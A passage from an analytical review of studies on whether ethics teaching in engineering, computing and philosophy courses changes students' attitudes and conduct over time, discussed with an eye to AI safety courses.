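Service-learning courses, which combine study with community service, had the most encouraging result, though it may be due to chance. Participants and non-participants began with nearly the same score, and only the participants became less willing to disengage. The justice measure has two parts, so there were six scores to compare for each of 15 experiences, or 90 comparisons. Four of these were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and about four or five would be expected by chance even if none of the experiences had any effect.

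The study could also have missed a modest effect, though its results are good evidence against a large lasting one. With groups of 94 and 127, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in how much the groups changed. If ethics instruction made a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, they would detect it only about three times in ten.

Attrition makes the results even less certain. About 70% of the original students are missing from the analysis. Among the Colorado students, 44% answered all three surveys, compared with 16% at Brigham Young, where many students leave for long religious missions. Women and white students made up a larger share of the final group than of American engineering students generally. The students who answered all three ethics surveys over four years were probably more interested in the subject than those who stopped,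 and students who already care have less room to improve.

Another weakness is how the survey measured exposure. Students answered a question about whether they had received formal ethics instruction, "e.g. a workshop, course", so someone who attended a single workshop counted the same as someone who took a semester-long course. Some students may have reported no instruction because they forgot a compulsory session inside a technical course or didn't think of it as ethics instruction. If ethics teaching raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, but a third of the students who report none have had it, that group's average will be 0.1 higher and the measured difference between the groups will shrink to 0.2.

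Howland and colleagues offer several explanations for their results, including that short-term gains may have faded by the last survey, but they emphasise self-selection most. Students who volunteered regularly rated an average of 7.3 of the 12 social and political issues as very important or essential, against 5.9 for other students. Students who received ethics instruction averaged 7.4, against 6.4 for those who did not. These gaps were about as wide in the first semester as at the end of the degree, so most of the difference must have existed before the volunteering or instruction.

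Self-selection explains the gaps well, but it alone does not explain why participants changed no more than other students, because a course could attract people who care about society and also make them care more. The courses may have had little effect, the effect may have faded, or the survey may not have been sensitive enough to detect it. Howland and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, concluding that a single ethics course is probably not substantial enough to have a measurable long-term effect on most students. That is plausible, though their data cannot rule out the other two.

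An average can also hide changes in individual students. Howland and colleagues describe a study by Bielefeldt and Canney (2016), who followed engineering students' attitudes to social responsibility for a year and a half. The average barely changed, but 20% of the students became more positive and 23% became less so, while the other 57% did not change significantly. An AI safety course that inspired some students and put off as many others would produce the same average as a course that had no effect.

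Students may also be losing interest for reasons unrelated to ethics teaching. Cech (2014) found that engineering students' commitment to public welfare declined over their degrees and did not recover when they started work. She blames a "culture of disengagement", in which students come to see ethics as separate from technical work. However, other large studies suggest that ethics remains important to engineering graduates throughout their careers, and moral disengagement stayed about the same overall in the four-university study. Whether researchers find a decline may therefore depend on where they survey students or what they ask.

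When students' concern for the public declines during a degree, a before-and-after survey will make a course that slows the decline look harmful. If concern fell from 70 to 60 points among students who did not take the course and from 70 to 66 among those who did, the course would have prevented 6 points of the decline. An evaluator who surveyed only the students who took it would record a loss of 4 points.

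### Computing courses

Studies in computing departments have found more encouraging results, but most covered much shorter periods. Diane Horton and her colleagues studied two ethics modules that the University of Toronto added to a second-level programming course in the winter term of 2021. According to *Notes on ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, a summary of their 2022 paper, the modules covered COVID-19 contact tracing, which involves both algorithms and a trade-off between privacy and public health. Students had to argue for the interests of an assigned group, such as health professionals or people for whom privacy mattered most.

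The 217 students in this course and 624 students in another second-level course without the modules answered six questions at the start and end of the study about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them. The maximum total was 42. The two groups started with similar averages, 28.1 and 27.9. By the end, the students who had taken the modules averaged 32.4 and the others 28.2. Subtracting the comparison group's small rise leaves a gain of 3.9 points, or about two-thirds of a point per question. The effect size was roughly 0.6, which is large for two modules.

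The equal starting scores make self-selection a less likely explanation than in most studies. But only 24% of the students who took the modules were women, compared with 38% of the comparison group, and fewer were the first in their families to go to university. The pandemic was also an unusually good time to interest students in contact tracing. In an abstract on the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* page, Horton and colleagues conclude that even a modest intervention can have a positive impact. That seems right for interest and confidence at the end of term. The team has since studied repeated modules and students' work placements.

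Researchers also found benefits at Northeastern University, where similar modules are based on philosophers' methods for analysing values. The modules had a positive effect on students' moral attitudes, and students left believing they were better prepared for ethical problems. The results from both universities concern how students felt about ethics. They do not contradict the finding that Drake's module did not improve moral reasoning, because a class could make students keener and more confident without changing how they reason about dilemmas.

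Evaluators in computing often write a new survey for each course, which makes results hard to compare. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, tested a set of questions that any department could use. They recruited two samples of American computing students and professionals through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had 474 and 464 participants. They used the first sample to find which questions belonged together and the second to check the result.

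The index has two scales for agency, the belief that people in computing can do something about ethical problems. One covers personal effectiveness, such as confidence in raising ethical issues with colleagues, and the other covers the belief that workplaces respond when employees raise them. Other scales measure how much people value ethics training and the perspectives of marginalised groups. Another measures techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve social problems. People who score high on it agree, for example, that computing could solve any problem with enough resources, or that a large enough dataset can overcome any bias in how it was collected.

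Padiyath and colleagues asked people in the second sample whether they had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism. They estimated how strongly having completed one was associated with each score, after adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and whether the person was still a student. The figures below are standardised coefficients, which can be read much like correlations.

| Scale | Relation to having taken an ethics course |
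|---|---|
| Personal effectiveness | 0.30 |
| Belief that workplaces respond | 0.27 |
| Techno-solutionism | 0.17 |
| Valuing ethics training | 0.11 |
| Valuing marginalised perspectives | 0.08 (not statistically significant) |

People who had taken a course felt more able to act, but were also more inclined to believe that technology can fix everything. Padiyath and colleagues suggest that courses may reinforce the idea that ethical challenges are technical puzzles. This would be a serious side effect for an AI safety course, because students might conclude that a better algorithm will solve problems that also depend on companies and governments.

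There are less worrying explanations. Optimistic people may give hopeful answers about themselves, their employers and technology. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because techno-solutionism had almost no correlation with valuing ethics training (0.03). Finally, people who chose to take a course may already have been more confident about technology, since nobody measured their attitudes beforehand.

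The gains in agency need similar caution. One question on the personal scale is whether people are better informed about ethics than most of their peers in software development. Anyone who has taken an ethics course has good reason to agree, even if the course changed nothing else. The workplace scale measures trust in employers, which could be misplaced. A graduate who expects managers to listen may speak up more often, or may see no need to look for a more responsible employer.

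### Which results support a causal reading

None of the main comparisons used random assignment, so each depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the course. That assumption is much easier to defend when researchers measured both groups before the course.

| Study | Groups compared | Measured before the teaching? | Main obstacle to a causal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and colleagues | Ethics course, module and untaught class | Yes | Whole classes may differ in teachers and students |
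| Horton and colleagues | Similar courses with and without modules | Yes | Different courses; students rated themselves |
| Howland and colleagues | Students who did and did not report each experience | Yes | Heavy attrition and a vague measure of exposure |
| Padiyath and colleagues | People who had and had not taken a course | No | Earlier attitudes unknown |
| Mazzola and colleagues | Former students of an elective and others from the same programme | No | Earlier attitudes unknown; low response |

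Drake, Horton and Howland all had measurements from before and after, so they could compare changes instead of final scores. Comparing changes removes any constant difference between the groups, for example if one group was always more interested in social issues. It gives the right answer if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the course. The Toronto comparison comes closest to meeting that condition because it covered a single term, the groups started with nearly equal scores, and students got the ethics teaching as part of the course instead of choosing it separately. The condition is harder to meet over four years because students who seek out ethics instruction also choose different friends, internships and courses.

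Self-selection is a bigger problem for surveys taken only after a course. Mazzola and colleagues asked people to rank nine criteria for a satisfying career. Those who had taken the ethics elective ranked contact with the people their work affects fourth, while the others ranked it sixth. These rankings are closer to a choice of work than most of the evidence here, and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. But the course was called "Engineering Ethics and the Public", and students who cared about the public were presumably more likely to sign up. Adjusting for gender, experience, degree and year of enrolment does not correct for this.

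Embedded ethics modules make better studies easy because departments can assign them at random. A department that teaches the same programming course in 20 separate groups could draw lots to decide which 10 receive the module. No student would have to choose an ethics course or miss any programming. The analysis would have to compare groups more than individual students, because students in a group share the same teacher and discussion. With only two groups, even several hundred students would not be enough to separate the module's effect from the teacher's.

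## How long the change lasts

Most evaluators stop measuring on the last day of a course, when students have just spent hours on its subject. The Toronto students who finished two ethics modules with more interest and confidence still had most of a degree ahead of them. For a course to affect someone's choice of research, some of that interest has to last through other courses, a first job and new colleagues.

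### Why some attitudes last

Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts, withstands counter-arguments and guides behaviour. In the 1980s Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model, in which much of this strength comes from how people formed the attitude. Elaboration means thinking through the arguments and connecting them with what one already knows. A student who has done this remembers several reasons for her view, so she still has others if she gives one up. If she agreed only because she liked the lecturer, she has little reason to keep the view once that impression fades.

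Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty tested this in 1992. They used a questionnaire to separate students who enjoy thinking hard from those who do not. Both groups watched an advertisement for an unfamiliar telephone answering machine and liked the product about equally right afterwards. Two days later, the students who enjoyed thinking still liked it, while the others had moved back towards their earlier opinion. In a companion experiment on the safety of a food additive, students who enjoyed thinking also kept their new opinion better after reading an opposing message.

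Two days is a short time, and an answering machine matters less to people than a career does. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. Still, two classes could give the same answers on the last day and very different ones a year later, depending on how much thought the students had put into them. Reading, writing and arguing with eight peers, as BlueDot's participants do, probably requires more thought than a guest lecture. But more thought does not guarantee agreement, because people who think hard about a weak argument tend to reject it.

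Attitudes also benefit from rehearsal. In experiments by Russell Fazio and his colleagues, people who had expressed an attitude several times reported it faster, and attitudes that come to mind quickly tend to predict behaviour better. A student who never discusses AI safety after the course doesn't get this practice.

The best-known evidence on how the people around a student affect the student's views comes from Bennington College, a small women's college in Vermont. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb taught there and studied its students from 1935 to 1939. Most came from wealthy, conservative families, but the teachers were mostly liberal. Before the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students supported the Republican, Alf Landon, compared with 15% of third- and fourth-year students. National events cannot easily explain the gap, because all the students lived through the same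 election. Newcomb also followed individual students and saw many become more liberal as they became part of college life.

Newcomb and his colleagues traced the women again in about 1960. Most were still liberal for their age and background, and about 60% preferred John F. Kennedy to Richard Nixon. *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991), by Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb, reports a follow-up from 1984. About three-quarters of the women favoured the Democrat, Walter Mondale, over Ronald Reagan, who won easily.

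Newcomb thought the women's later surroundings helped to preserve their views. Many had married men and made friends who shared their views, while those who had become conservative again had often married conservative men. But a woman with firm liberal views would be more likely to choose a liberal husband, so this does not prove that husbands and friends kept the women liberal. Either way, an attitude that leads people to choose like-minded company is more likely to last.

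The Bennington study is good evidence that views formed at college can last fifty years, but weak evidence that a course can produce such views. The students lived among their teachers and classmates for up to four years, and holding liberal opinions helped them win respect. A 30-hour reading group resembles the Bennington experience more if its members keep meeting afterwards, or if it introduces them to people who already work in the field.

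### One semester

Part of the gain in interest and confidence seems to last into the next semester, but fading can begin much sooner. Relias Media's *Interventions Aim to Promote Ethical Research Practices* describes an experiment in which graduate students received one hour of training on questionable research practices, such as reporting only the analyses that worked. A week later, they judged these practices to be more unethical than they had before the training. After a month, their judgements had moved partway back. One of the researchers, Donald Sacco, was encouraged that an hour had any effect and hoped that the effect of several sessions would last longer. First-semester students already recognised most of the practices as dubious, so the training had little room to change their minds.

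Diane Horton and three colleagues at the University of Toronto tested whether repeated teaching helps. In the 2021–22 academic year, they surveyed computing students before and after ethics modules in several courses. Some students took modules in both the autumn and winter semesters. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a Toronto module typically takes two hours of class, plus preparation and a graded assignment.

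In *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?*, a podcast episode named after Horton's 2023 paper, O'Leary says that students' attitudes and confidence rose after the first module, fell part of the way back before the next one, and then rose again after it. O'Leary describes the final scores as higher than those after the first module, but Horton and colleagues write only that the later module "restored" the earlier gain.

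Some students may have given generous answers straight after a class they enjoyed, or answers they thought their teachers wanted, so the fall between modules need not mean that they forgot anything. The survey at the start of the next semester would then be the better estimate of what the first module achieved. The later rise could be another burst of enthusiasm that would fade in the same way. Grosz and her colleagues at Harvard expected the effect of their modules to build up over many courses, but in these results, repeated modules seem to maintain the effect more than increase it.

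Horton and colleagues also found that students who took two modules in one semester did not score significantly higher than those who took one. They concluded that one module is enough to reach a certain level of interest and confidence, and that departments should space out later modules. In their abstract for the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, they suggest that a modest number of periodic modules over a degree may be enough to sustain the gains.

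Spacing modules out is reasonable advice, but the evidence that a second module adds nothing is weak. In one comparison, students who had taken two modules did not differ significantly even from students who had taken none. If the researchers could not detect the combined effect of two modules, they had little chance of detecting the smaller effect of adding one. O'Leary also notes that students may have enjoyed the second module less than the first, or connected with it less.

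More teaching in the same month is different from a reminder a year later. If the main problem is that the effect of the teaching fades, a department with money for four modules should probably teach one in each year of the degree instead of all four in the first.

Even a partial gain may not last in choices that affect a researcher's own interests. In the small conflict-of-interest study described earlier, participants' median willingness to take corporate money had returned to its starting level by the follow-up.

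### Six months

At six months, there is some evidence that students retain what they learned, but little that they use it more. *Effects of a Novel Responsible Conduct of Research Training Program* (August 2026) covers three cohorts of biology and biomedical doctoral students. The first cohort, of 109 students, took an existing research-integrity course. The next two, with 195 students in total, took a version revised to be more culturally inclusive. Students in the revised course scored higher on professional decision-making, but the two versions ran in different years, so differences between the cohorts may account for some of the gap.

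The researchers then tested whether reminders would help, this time randomly assigning some of the 195 students to receive a monthly exercise for five months after the course. In each exercise, students described a recent professional challenge, what they had done about it, and how they intended to use the course's decision-making strategies in future. This is close to the kind of practice that research on rehearsal supports, since students had to recall the material and apply it to their own work.

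The exercises did not increase students' reported use of the strategies, but most of the 11 students the researchers interviewed thought the exercises had made them more reflective and deliberate. Without a randomly assigned comparison group, the researchers might have taken those interviews as evidence that the exercises worked. Still, the null result does not rule out a modest benefit. Even if all 195 students had stayed and the groups had been equal in size, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.4 standard deviations. Students may also be poor judges of how often they use a strategy, especially once it has become a habit.

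Students with low scores before the course made gains in decision-making and still had them six months later. The course may have helped those who most needed it, but a statistical effect called regression to the mean can produce the same pattern even when nobody has learned anything.

A test score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, such as whether the student slept well or happened to recognise a question. The lowest scorers on any test include many people who had bad luck that day. When they take a similar test again, their luck will be ordinary on average, so their scores will tend to rise. If nobody's ability changes and scores are as widely spread on both tests, the expected result is:

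expected second score = class average + *r* × (first score − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If luck played no part, *r* would be 1 and each student would be expected to get the same score again. Suppose instead that *r* is 0.7, the class average is 60 and the standard deviation is 10. In a large class whose scores follow a bell curve, the averages for each quarter of the class would be:

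| Quarter of the class, by first score | First test | Second test, with no learning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 47 | 51 | +4 |
| Second lowest | 57 | 58 | +1 |
| Second highest | 63 | 62 | −1 |
| Highest | 73 | 69 | −4 |

The lowest quarter appears to gain about 0.4 standard deviations, as large as the average effect on judgement that Katsarov and his colleagues found in their meta-analysis. The gain would also seem to last, because the students who were unlucky on the first test would not be unlucky again six months later and would still score about 51.

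The doctoral students' gains may still have been real, since people who start with low scores have more to learn. Researchers can separate real gains from regression to the mean by comparing low scorers who took the course with equally low scorers who did not, because both groups will regress by the same amount. They can also report the average change for the whole class, where good and bad luck roughly cancel out. The same caution applies to AI safety organisers' claims that their most sceptical participants changed their minds the most.

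A study outside safety and ethics gives a clearer picture of what students retain. *Durability of Students’ Learning Strategies Use and Beliefs Following a Classroom Intervention* (Yüksel, Green and Vlach, 2025) followed up an introductory psychology class at about six months. The class had included a lecture on which study methods work, and weekly cumulative quizzes gave students practice with them. Other sections of the course covered study methods much more briefly. Students rated 16 methods, such as rereading and practice tests, on effectiveness and on how often they used them.

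The students who had received the extra teaching still knew which methods worked, and they reported using poor ones less. They reported using good methods about as much as before, while students in the ordinary sections had cut back on them, so the benefit was in avoiding that decline.

Students blamed a lack of time, procrastination and the appeal of short-term results for the gap between what they knew and what they did. Researchers under pressure to publish could give the same reasons for neglecting safety work. Of the 316 students contacted, only 15 from the special section and 39 from the others provided usable data, so the comparison is only suggestive. Those who replied may also have been unusually conscientious.

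### Several years

Most of the favourable evidence for effects lasting several years comes from people who say they remember being taught. Cech and Finelli (2024), in *Learning to prioritize the public good*, asked a representative sample of practising American engineers whether they had received training in their responsibilities to the public, and where. Engineers who remembered such training from engineering classes were more likely to understand their duty to protect public health and safety, to see ethical responsibilities as important in their own jobs, to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and to have acted on a concern. Nearly a third reported no training at all.

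In *Are tomorrow’s engineers ready to face AI’s ethical challenges?*, Goldenkoff and Cech report that, in this survey of more than 500 engineers, those with training were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue and 52% more likely to have taken action. These are relative differences, so "30% more likely" could mean 13% instead of 10%, or 52% instead of 40%. Part of the difference in action must come from the difference in noticing. If both figures are ratios of shares, and only engineers who noticed an issue acted, those with training were about 17% more likely to act once they had noticed one (1.52 ÷ 1.30 = 1.17).

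The weakness of the survey is that it depends on what engineers remember. People who care about ethics are more likely to remember an ethics class, and someone who has just dealt with a safety problem has good reason to think back to one. In an invented example, 1,000 engineers all took the same class, which had no effect on any of them. Half of them care about ethics, and 80% of these remember the class, compared with 40% of the others. Of those who care, 40% have noticed an ethical issue at work, compared with 20% of the rest:

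| | Engineers | Noticed an issue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the class | 600 | 200 | 33% |
| Do not remember it | 400 | 100 | 25% |

The engineers who remember the class are a third more likely to have noticed an issue, slightly more than the difference in the real survey. In this example, 40% would also tell a researcher they had never had any training.

Cech and Finelli found that training in workplaces, professional societies and other parts of college had comparatively little relation to engineers' views or actions. This counts against memory being the whole explanation, because if caring about ethics simply made engineers remember training, they should remember it from those places too. However, engineers who chose an ethics elective may have cared about the subject already, while workplace training is often compulsory. University records of who took which course would remove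 the need to rely on memory, but would not correct for self-selection.

A smaller survey, listed with Cech and Finelli's in the National Science Foundation's public repository, randomly gave each of 120 employed American engineers one of four ethical dilemmas. Those who remembered undergraduate training felt better prepared, and they were less likely to dismiss the dilemma as irrelevant to their work or to fear losing their colleagues' respect if they reported it. The researchers did not randomly assign the training, so this survey has the same weakness as the larger one.

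In the four-university study by Howland and her colleagues, students who reported ethics instruction already differed from the others in their first semester. If the same is true of practising engineers, much of the difference in Cech and Finelli's survey existed before any teaching. That possibility is a good reason not to treat the 30% and 52% as effects of a course.

The people around an engineer may also weaken the engineer's concern for the public. That might explain why this concern did not recover at work among the 326 students in Cech's earlier study, described in *More complicated than most think* (Cech, 2024). Even supportive surroundings may not be enough. In another study listed with Cech and Finelli's, researchers interviewed 26 students at two engineering programmes that emphasise public welfare and found that they still struggled to defend their identity as engineers and to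 justify non-technical work. Bennington's students had the opposite experience because the college's most respected members already held the new views.

Beliefs about facts may need less support from other people to last. Yüksel and colleagues also surveyed students who had taken the special psychology section within the previous five years, and these students still knew which study methods were effective. However, knowing that practice tests work is very different from believing that one should change careers, and colleagues are unlikely to argue for rereading instead of practice tests.

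Longer studies are possible, since researchers tracked students' food purchases for three years after a randomised experiment with a lecture on meat and climate change. Long follow-ups matter because the same early results can precede very different long-term outcomes. Suppose a course raises interest by 4 points, and 2 points remain a semester later. If the gain keeps halving every semester, only 0.004 points will be left after five years. If the remaining gain is stable, all 2 points will still be there. A third survey two semesters later could distinguish these cases, since the gain would be 0.5 points in the first and 2 in the second.

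The average also doesn't show which students kept the gain. A two-point gain could remain because every student lost half of their new interest, or because half of the students kept all of it and the others kept none. A charity looking for a few future researchers would much prefer the second case, so it should follow individual students as well as the class average.

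## Whether conduct changes

A student may still care about AI safety years after a course but never act on it. Most evaluators would miss this because they ask students about their views or plans. Psychologists have measured the gap between plans and actions in other areas of life, and a few researchers have checked what students did after a class by looking at the essays they wrote or what they ate for lunch.

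### From intentions to actions

In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 randomised experiments on programmes that strengthened people's intention to do something. Each experiment also measured whether people then did it. In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) compare the results with those of two later reviews of the same kind, by Rhodes and Dickau and by McDermott and colleagues. The effects are given in standard deviations.

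| Review | Experiments | Behaviours | Effect on intention | Effect on behaviour | Behaviour ÷ intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | Various | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | Exercise | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | Exercise and healthy eating | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Few short courses would change intentions by as much as 0.66. Suppose an AI safety course strengthens students' intention to run safety tests on the models they build by 0.2. If behaviour changes in the same proportion as in Webb and Sheeran's review, it will change by 0.2 × 0.55, or 0.11. To convert this into a share of students, assume that their inclination to run the tests follows a bell curve and that everyone above a fixed point on it runs them. The course would then raise the share who run the tests from 50% to about 54%, or from 2% to about 2.6%, depending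 on how many would have run them anyway.

Even these figures may be too high. Webb and Sheeran found 15 more experiments in which intentions had barely changed (0.07), yet behaviour had still changed by 0.20. So some of the behaviour change in the main 47 experiments probably had other causes, such as greater confidence. Intentions changed by 0.59 more in the 47 than in the 15, but behaviour changed by only 0.16 more, or 0.27 for each unit of intention. At that rate, the imaginary course would change behaviour by about 0.05 through students' intentions, raising the shares from 50% to 52% and from 2% to 2.3%.

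There is also a bias in the other direction, because the reviewers selected experiments with a statistically significant change in intention, and some of those will have reached significance by chance. The true average effect on intention is probably below 0.66, so behaviour may follow intention more closely than the table suggests. The 15 extra experiments also give course organisers some reason for hope, since a course could change what students do without changing the plans they report.

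Some intentions predict behaviour much better than others. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated with later behaviour at 0.60 among people with stable intentions and at 0.27 among people with unstable ones. Intentions also predict behaviour less well when the goal is difficult or conflicts with other goals. A plan to work on AI safety that a student forms in the last week of a course is new, hard to carry out, and competes with plans to finish a thesis and earn a salary.

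In the worst case, students' intentions change but their conduct does not. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) describes three randomised experiments with a 20-minute film. Viewers' intentions to eat less meat changed a great deal, but their eating did not. Mathur and colleagues recommend hiding the purpose of such studies from participants, who may otherwise say what they think the researchers want to hear. The organisers of an AI safety course can hardly hide its purpose, so there is good reason to distrust what students say on the last day about their plans.

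### A plagiarism tutorial

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel looked for direct evidence of how students behave after ethics teaching and found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of donations to student charities. He concluded that they suggested no overall effect but were too few to settle the question.

One of the best experiments on conduct concerns plagiarism. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *Rational Ignorance in Education*, recruited 28 social science and humanities courses at a selective American college. They paired the courses, often matching two taught by the same instructor, and randomly chose one from each pair. Students in the chosen courses had to complete an online tutorial before they could upload their essays. It had 18 screens, with side-by-side examples of correct and incorrect source use,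 followed by a nine-question quiz that explained each answer. Over 97% of these students finished it. Students in both groups were unaware that they were part of a study.

The researchers ran about 1,250 essays through plagiarism-detection software and read the suspicious ones themselves, because the software often flagged properly quoted text. In the courses without the tutorial, 3.3% of essays contained plagiarism. The tutorial reduced this by about 2 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds. If each group wrote half of the essays, that is about 8 plagiarised essays with the tutorial and 21 without it. These are small numbers, but the course without the tutorial had the higher rate in 11 of the 14 pairs and the lower rate in only one.

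Dee and Jacob also surveyed the students a month after the semester ended to find out why the tutorial had worked, and about half responded. Almost all of those who had taken the tutorial answered three questions about plagiarism correctly, compared with 87% of the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought a professor was to detect or punish plagiarism. The tutorial therefore seems to have worked mainly by teaching students what plagiarism is, not by frightening them. Most of the plagiarism consisted of sentences and phrases copied without attribution, which students might well do without realising it was wrong. The benefit was greatest among students with low admissions-test scores, who plagiarised most.

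This is strong evidence that a short compulsory exercise can change conduct when people break a rule because they don't understand it. A developer who skips a safety test because she has never heard of it is in a similar position, but a tutorial would probably do little for one who skips it because her manager wants to release the product on Friday. The plagiarism tutorial was also well timed, since students took it in the same semester as the essays and could not submit an essay without it.

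### Classes about meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, studied four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, where students had no rule to follow about eating meat. In one week of the term, about half of the discussion groups read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat and debated it for 50 minutes. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. Students in both groups could also watch a video.

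The researchers disagreed about what would happen. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for his arguments against eating meat, expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he and Joshua Rust had found that even professional ethicists, who have far more exposure to ethics than students, behaved no better than other professors on many measures. These included donating to charity, answering students' emails and returning library books. Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but reported eating it about as often.

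Students' purchases changed, as Cokelet and Singer had expected. The researchers obtained campus receipts for 495 students and focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to exclude most snacks. The share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52% among those who had discussed charity. Opinions also changed, with 43% of students in the meat groups agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups.

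Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the study with new students and registered their main predictions in advance. This time everyone in the philosophy courses discussed meat, and the comparison group had not taken the courses. Meat purchases fell again. The table's figures for the climate talk, an experiment at another college, cover all lunches and dinners.

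| Teaching | Taught students, before | Taught students, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat ethics, first study | 52% | 45% | 52% | 52% |
| Meat ethics, second study | 51% | 42% | 52% | 53% |
| Climate talk, first weeks | 58% | 54% | 65–67% | 65–67% |

Neither philosophy study was a clean randomised experiment. In the first, the researchers assigned many of the spring students to groups almost at random but could not do so in the autumn. The teaching assistants chose their topics, and all who taught meat ethics were vegetarians. The second study dealt with that problem, because most of its teaching assistants ate meat and their students cut back by a similar amount. But it had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she could not rule out some unknown difference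 between the groups in the first study, and that if one class really could change people's diets, something else could change them back.

The first study also found no effect in a test where researchers gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. A third of the students used it, and in both groups 10% of those who did chose something without meat. With so few vouchers used, this result does not count heavily against the evidence from receipts, but it does show that the effect did not appear in every test. Still, two studies with similar results from real purchases are much better evidence than any survey, and an effect of several percentage points is likely.

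In the first study, 42% of the meat groups said they planned to choose vegetarian or non-factory-farmed food when they could, compared with 37% of the charity groups. This 5-point gap is no larger than the change in purchases, so behaviour did not lag behind intention here, although it did in the meta-analyses. But students' plans only weakly predicted which of them would buy meat. In the second study, some students said they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for at least the next month. Meat still appeared in 32% of their larger purchases, compared with 47% for everyone else. An AI safety organiser who used a questionnaire to identify future safety researchers could misjudge many students in the same way.

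The pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and his colleagues from following students for a year or more. In the first study, the effect seemed to last for at least several weeks. The longest follow-up comes from Occidental College, also in California. Economists there randomly assigned classes to hear either a talk of about 55 minutes on meat, climate change and health, or one on economic inequality. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023) analyzed records of more than 100,000 meals in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*. They estimated that the talk on meat reduced meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal over the three years.

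Accounts of the first year differ. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that meat purchases in the taught classes slowly returned to about their original level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* reports that the effect was stronger in the first semester but still statistically significant over the full year. The results are hard to interpret partly because the classes that heard the climate talk were already buying less meat before it, by 7 to 9 percentage points. Only ten classes took part in the first-year study, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, especially if friends take classes together and also eat together. An analyst who ignored the original gap would find an apparent effect in every later year even if the talk had done nothing. Comparing how much each group changed avoids that mistake. The immediate fall is fairly convincing because it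 agrees with the results from Riverside. The claim that it lasted for three years needs to be tested in another experiment with more classes.

### Why a career is harder to change than a lunch

Lunch choices are unusually easy to influence. A student who decides to eat less meat knows what to do at the counter, but one who decides to "help make AI safe" may have no idea where to start. Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time* also points out that Occidental's dining service always offered plant-based meals at the same price, so students didn't have to learn to cook or pay more. Changing fields can require years of retraining and mean giving up a higher salary elsewhere.

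Students can also eat less meat at lunch without giving it up. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues searched the first study's receipts for students who had become vegetarians and found only one clear case. Most of the effect came from many students each buying somewhat less meat. A fall from 52% to 45% is equivalent to changing one purchase in every 14. A researcher can't make such a small change by taking a job at a safety laboratory, although she could spend a few hours a week on a safety project.

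The charity groups' results hint at what happens when teachers ask more of students. These groups discussed an article arguing that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries instead of saving a life. Afterwards, they were less inclined to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries than students who had discussed meat, by 0.25 standard deviations. They may have resented the demand. They may also have come to count more things as luxuries, such as regular restaurant meals, and realised how much they would have to give up. Nobody measured their spending or donations, but the result suggests that telling students they have a duty to abandon their chosen careers may make them less willing to do so.

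People rarely choose a career, but that is probably not the main obstacle to changing their choice. Sheeran and his colleagues reviewed 87 programmes that had changed people's attitudes, a review Conner and Norman also describe. The programmes had larger effects on things people do occasionally to stay healthy, such as going for cancer screening, than on things they do often, such as following a diet. People repeat daily behaviour out of habit, while an occasional decision gives them a reason to stop and think. The screening result may not carry over to careers, though, because a career takes much longer than an appointment of an hour or so. The programmes also had larger effects when they asked people to do more of something than when they asked them to do less, which may favour courses that encourage safety work over courses that discourage risky work.

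A career is also the product of many smaller decisions, so it matters how long the effect of a course lasts. In an invented example, a student has to take five steps to enter AI safety, such as reading further, finding a supervisor and completing a project. Without the course, the chance of taking each step is 45%, provided that the student has taken the ones before it. The chance of taking all five is 0.45⁵, or 1.8%. Suppose the course raises the chance of a step by 7 points, about as much as the first philosophy class changed meat purchases:

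| How long the effect lasts | Calculation | Chance of entering the field |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.45⁵ | 1.8% |
| First step only | 0.52 × 0.45⁴ | 2.1% |
| All five steps | 0.52⁵ | 3.8% |

In this example, a modest effect that lasts through every step doubles the number of students who enter the field, while one that fades after the first step barely raises it. The example assumes that a course can influence every step equally, but some steps, such as getting a job offer, depend mostly on other people.

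### Software developers and scientists

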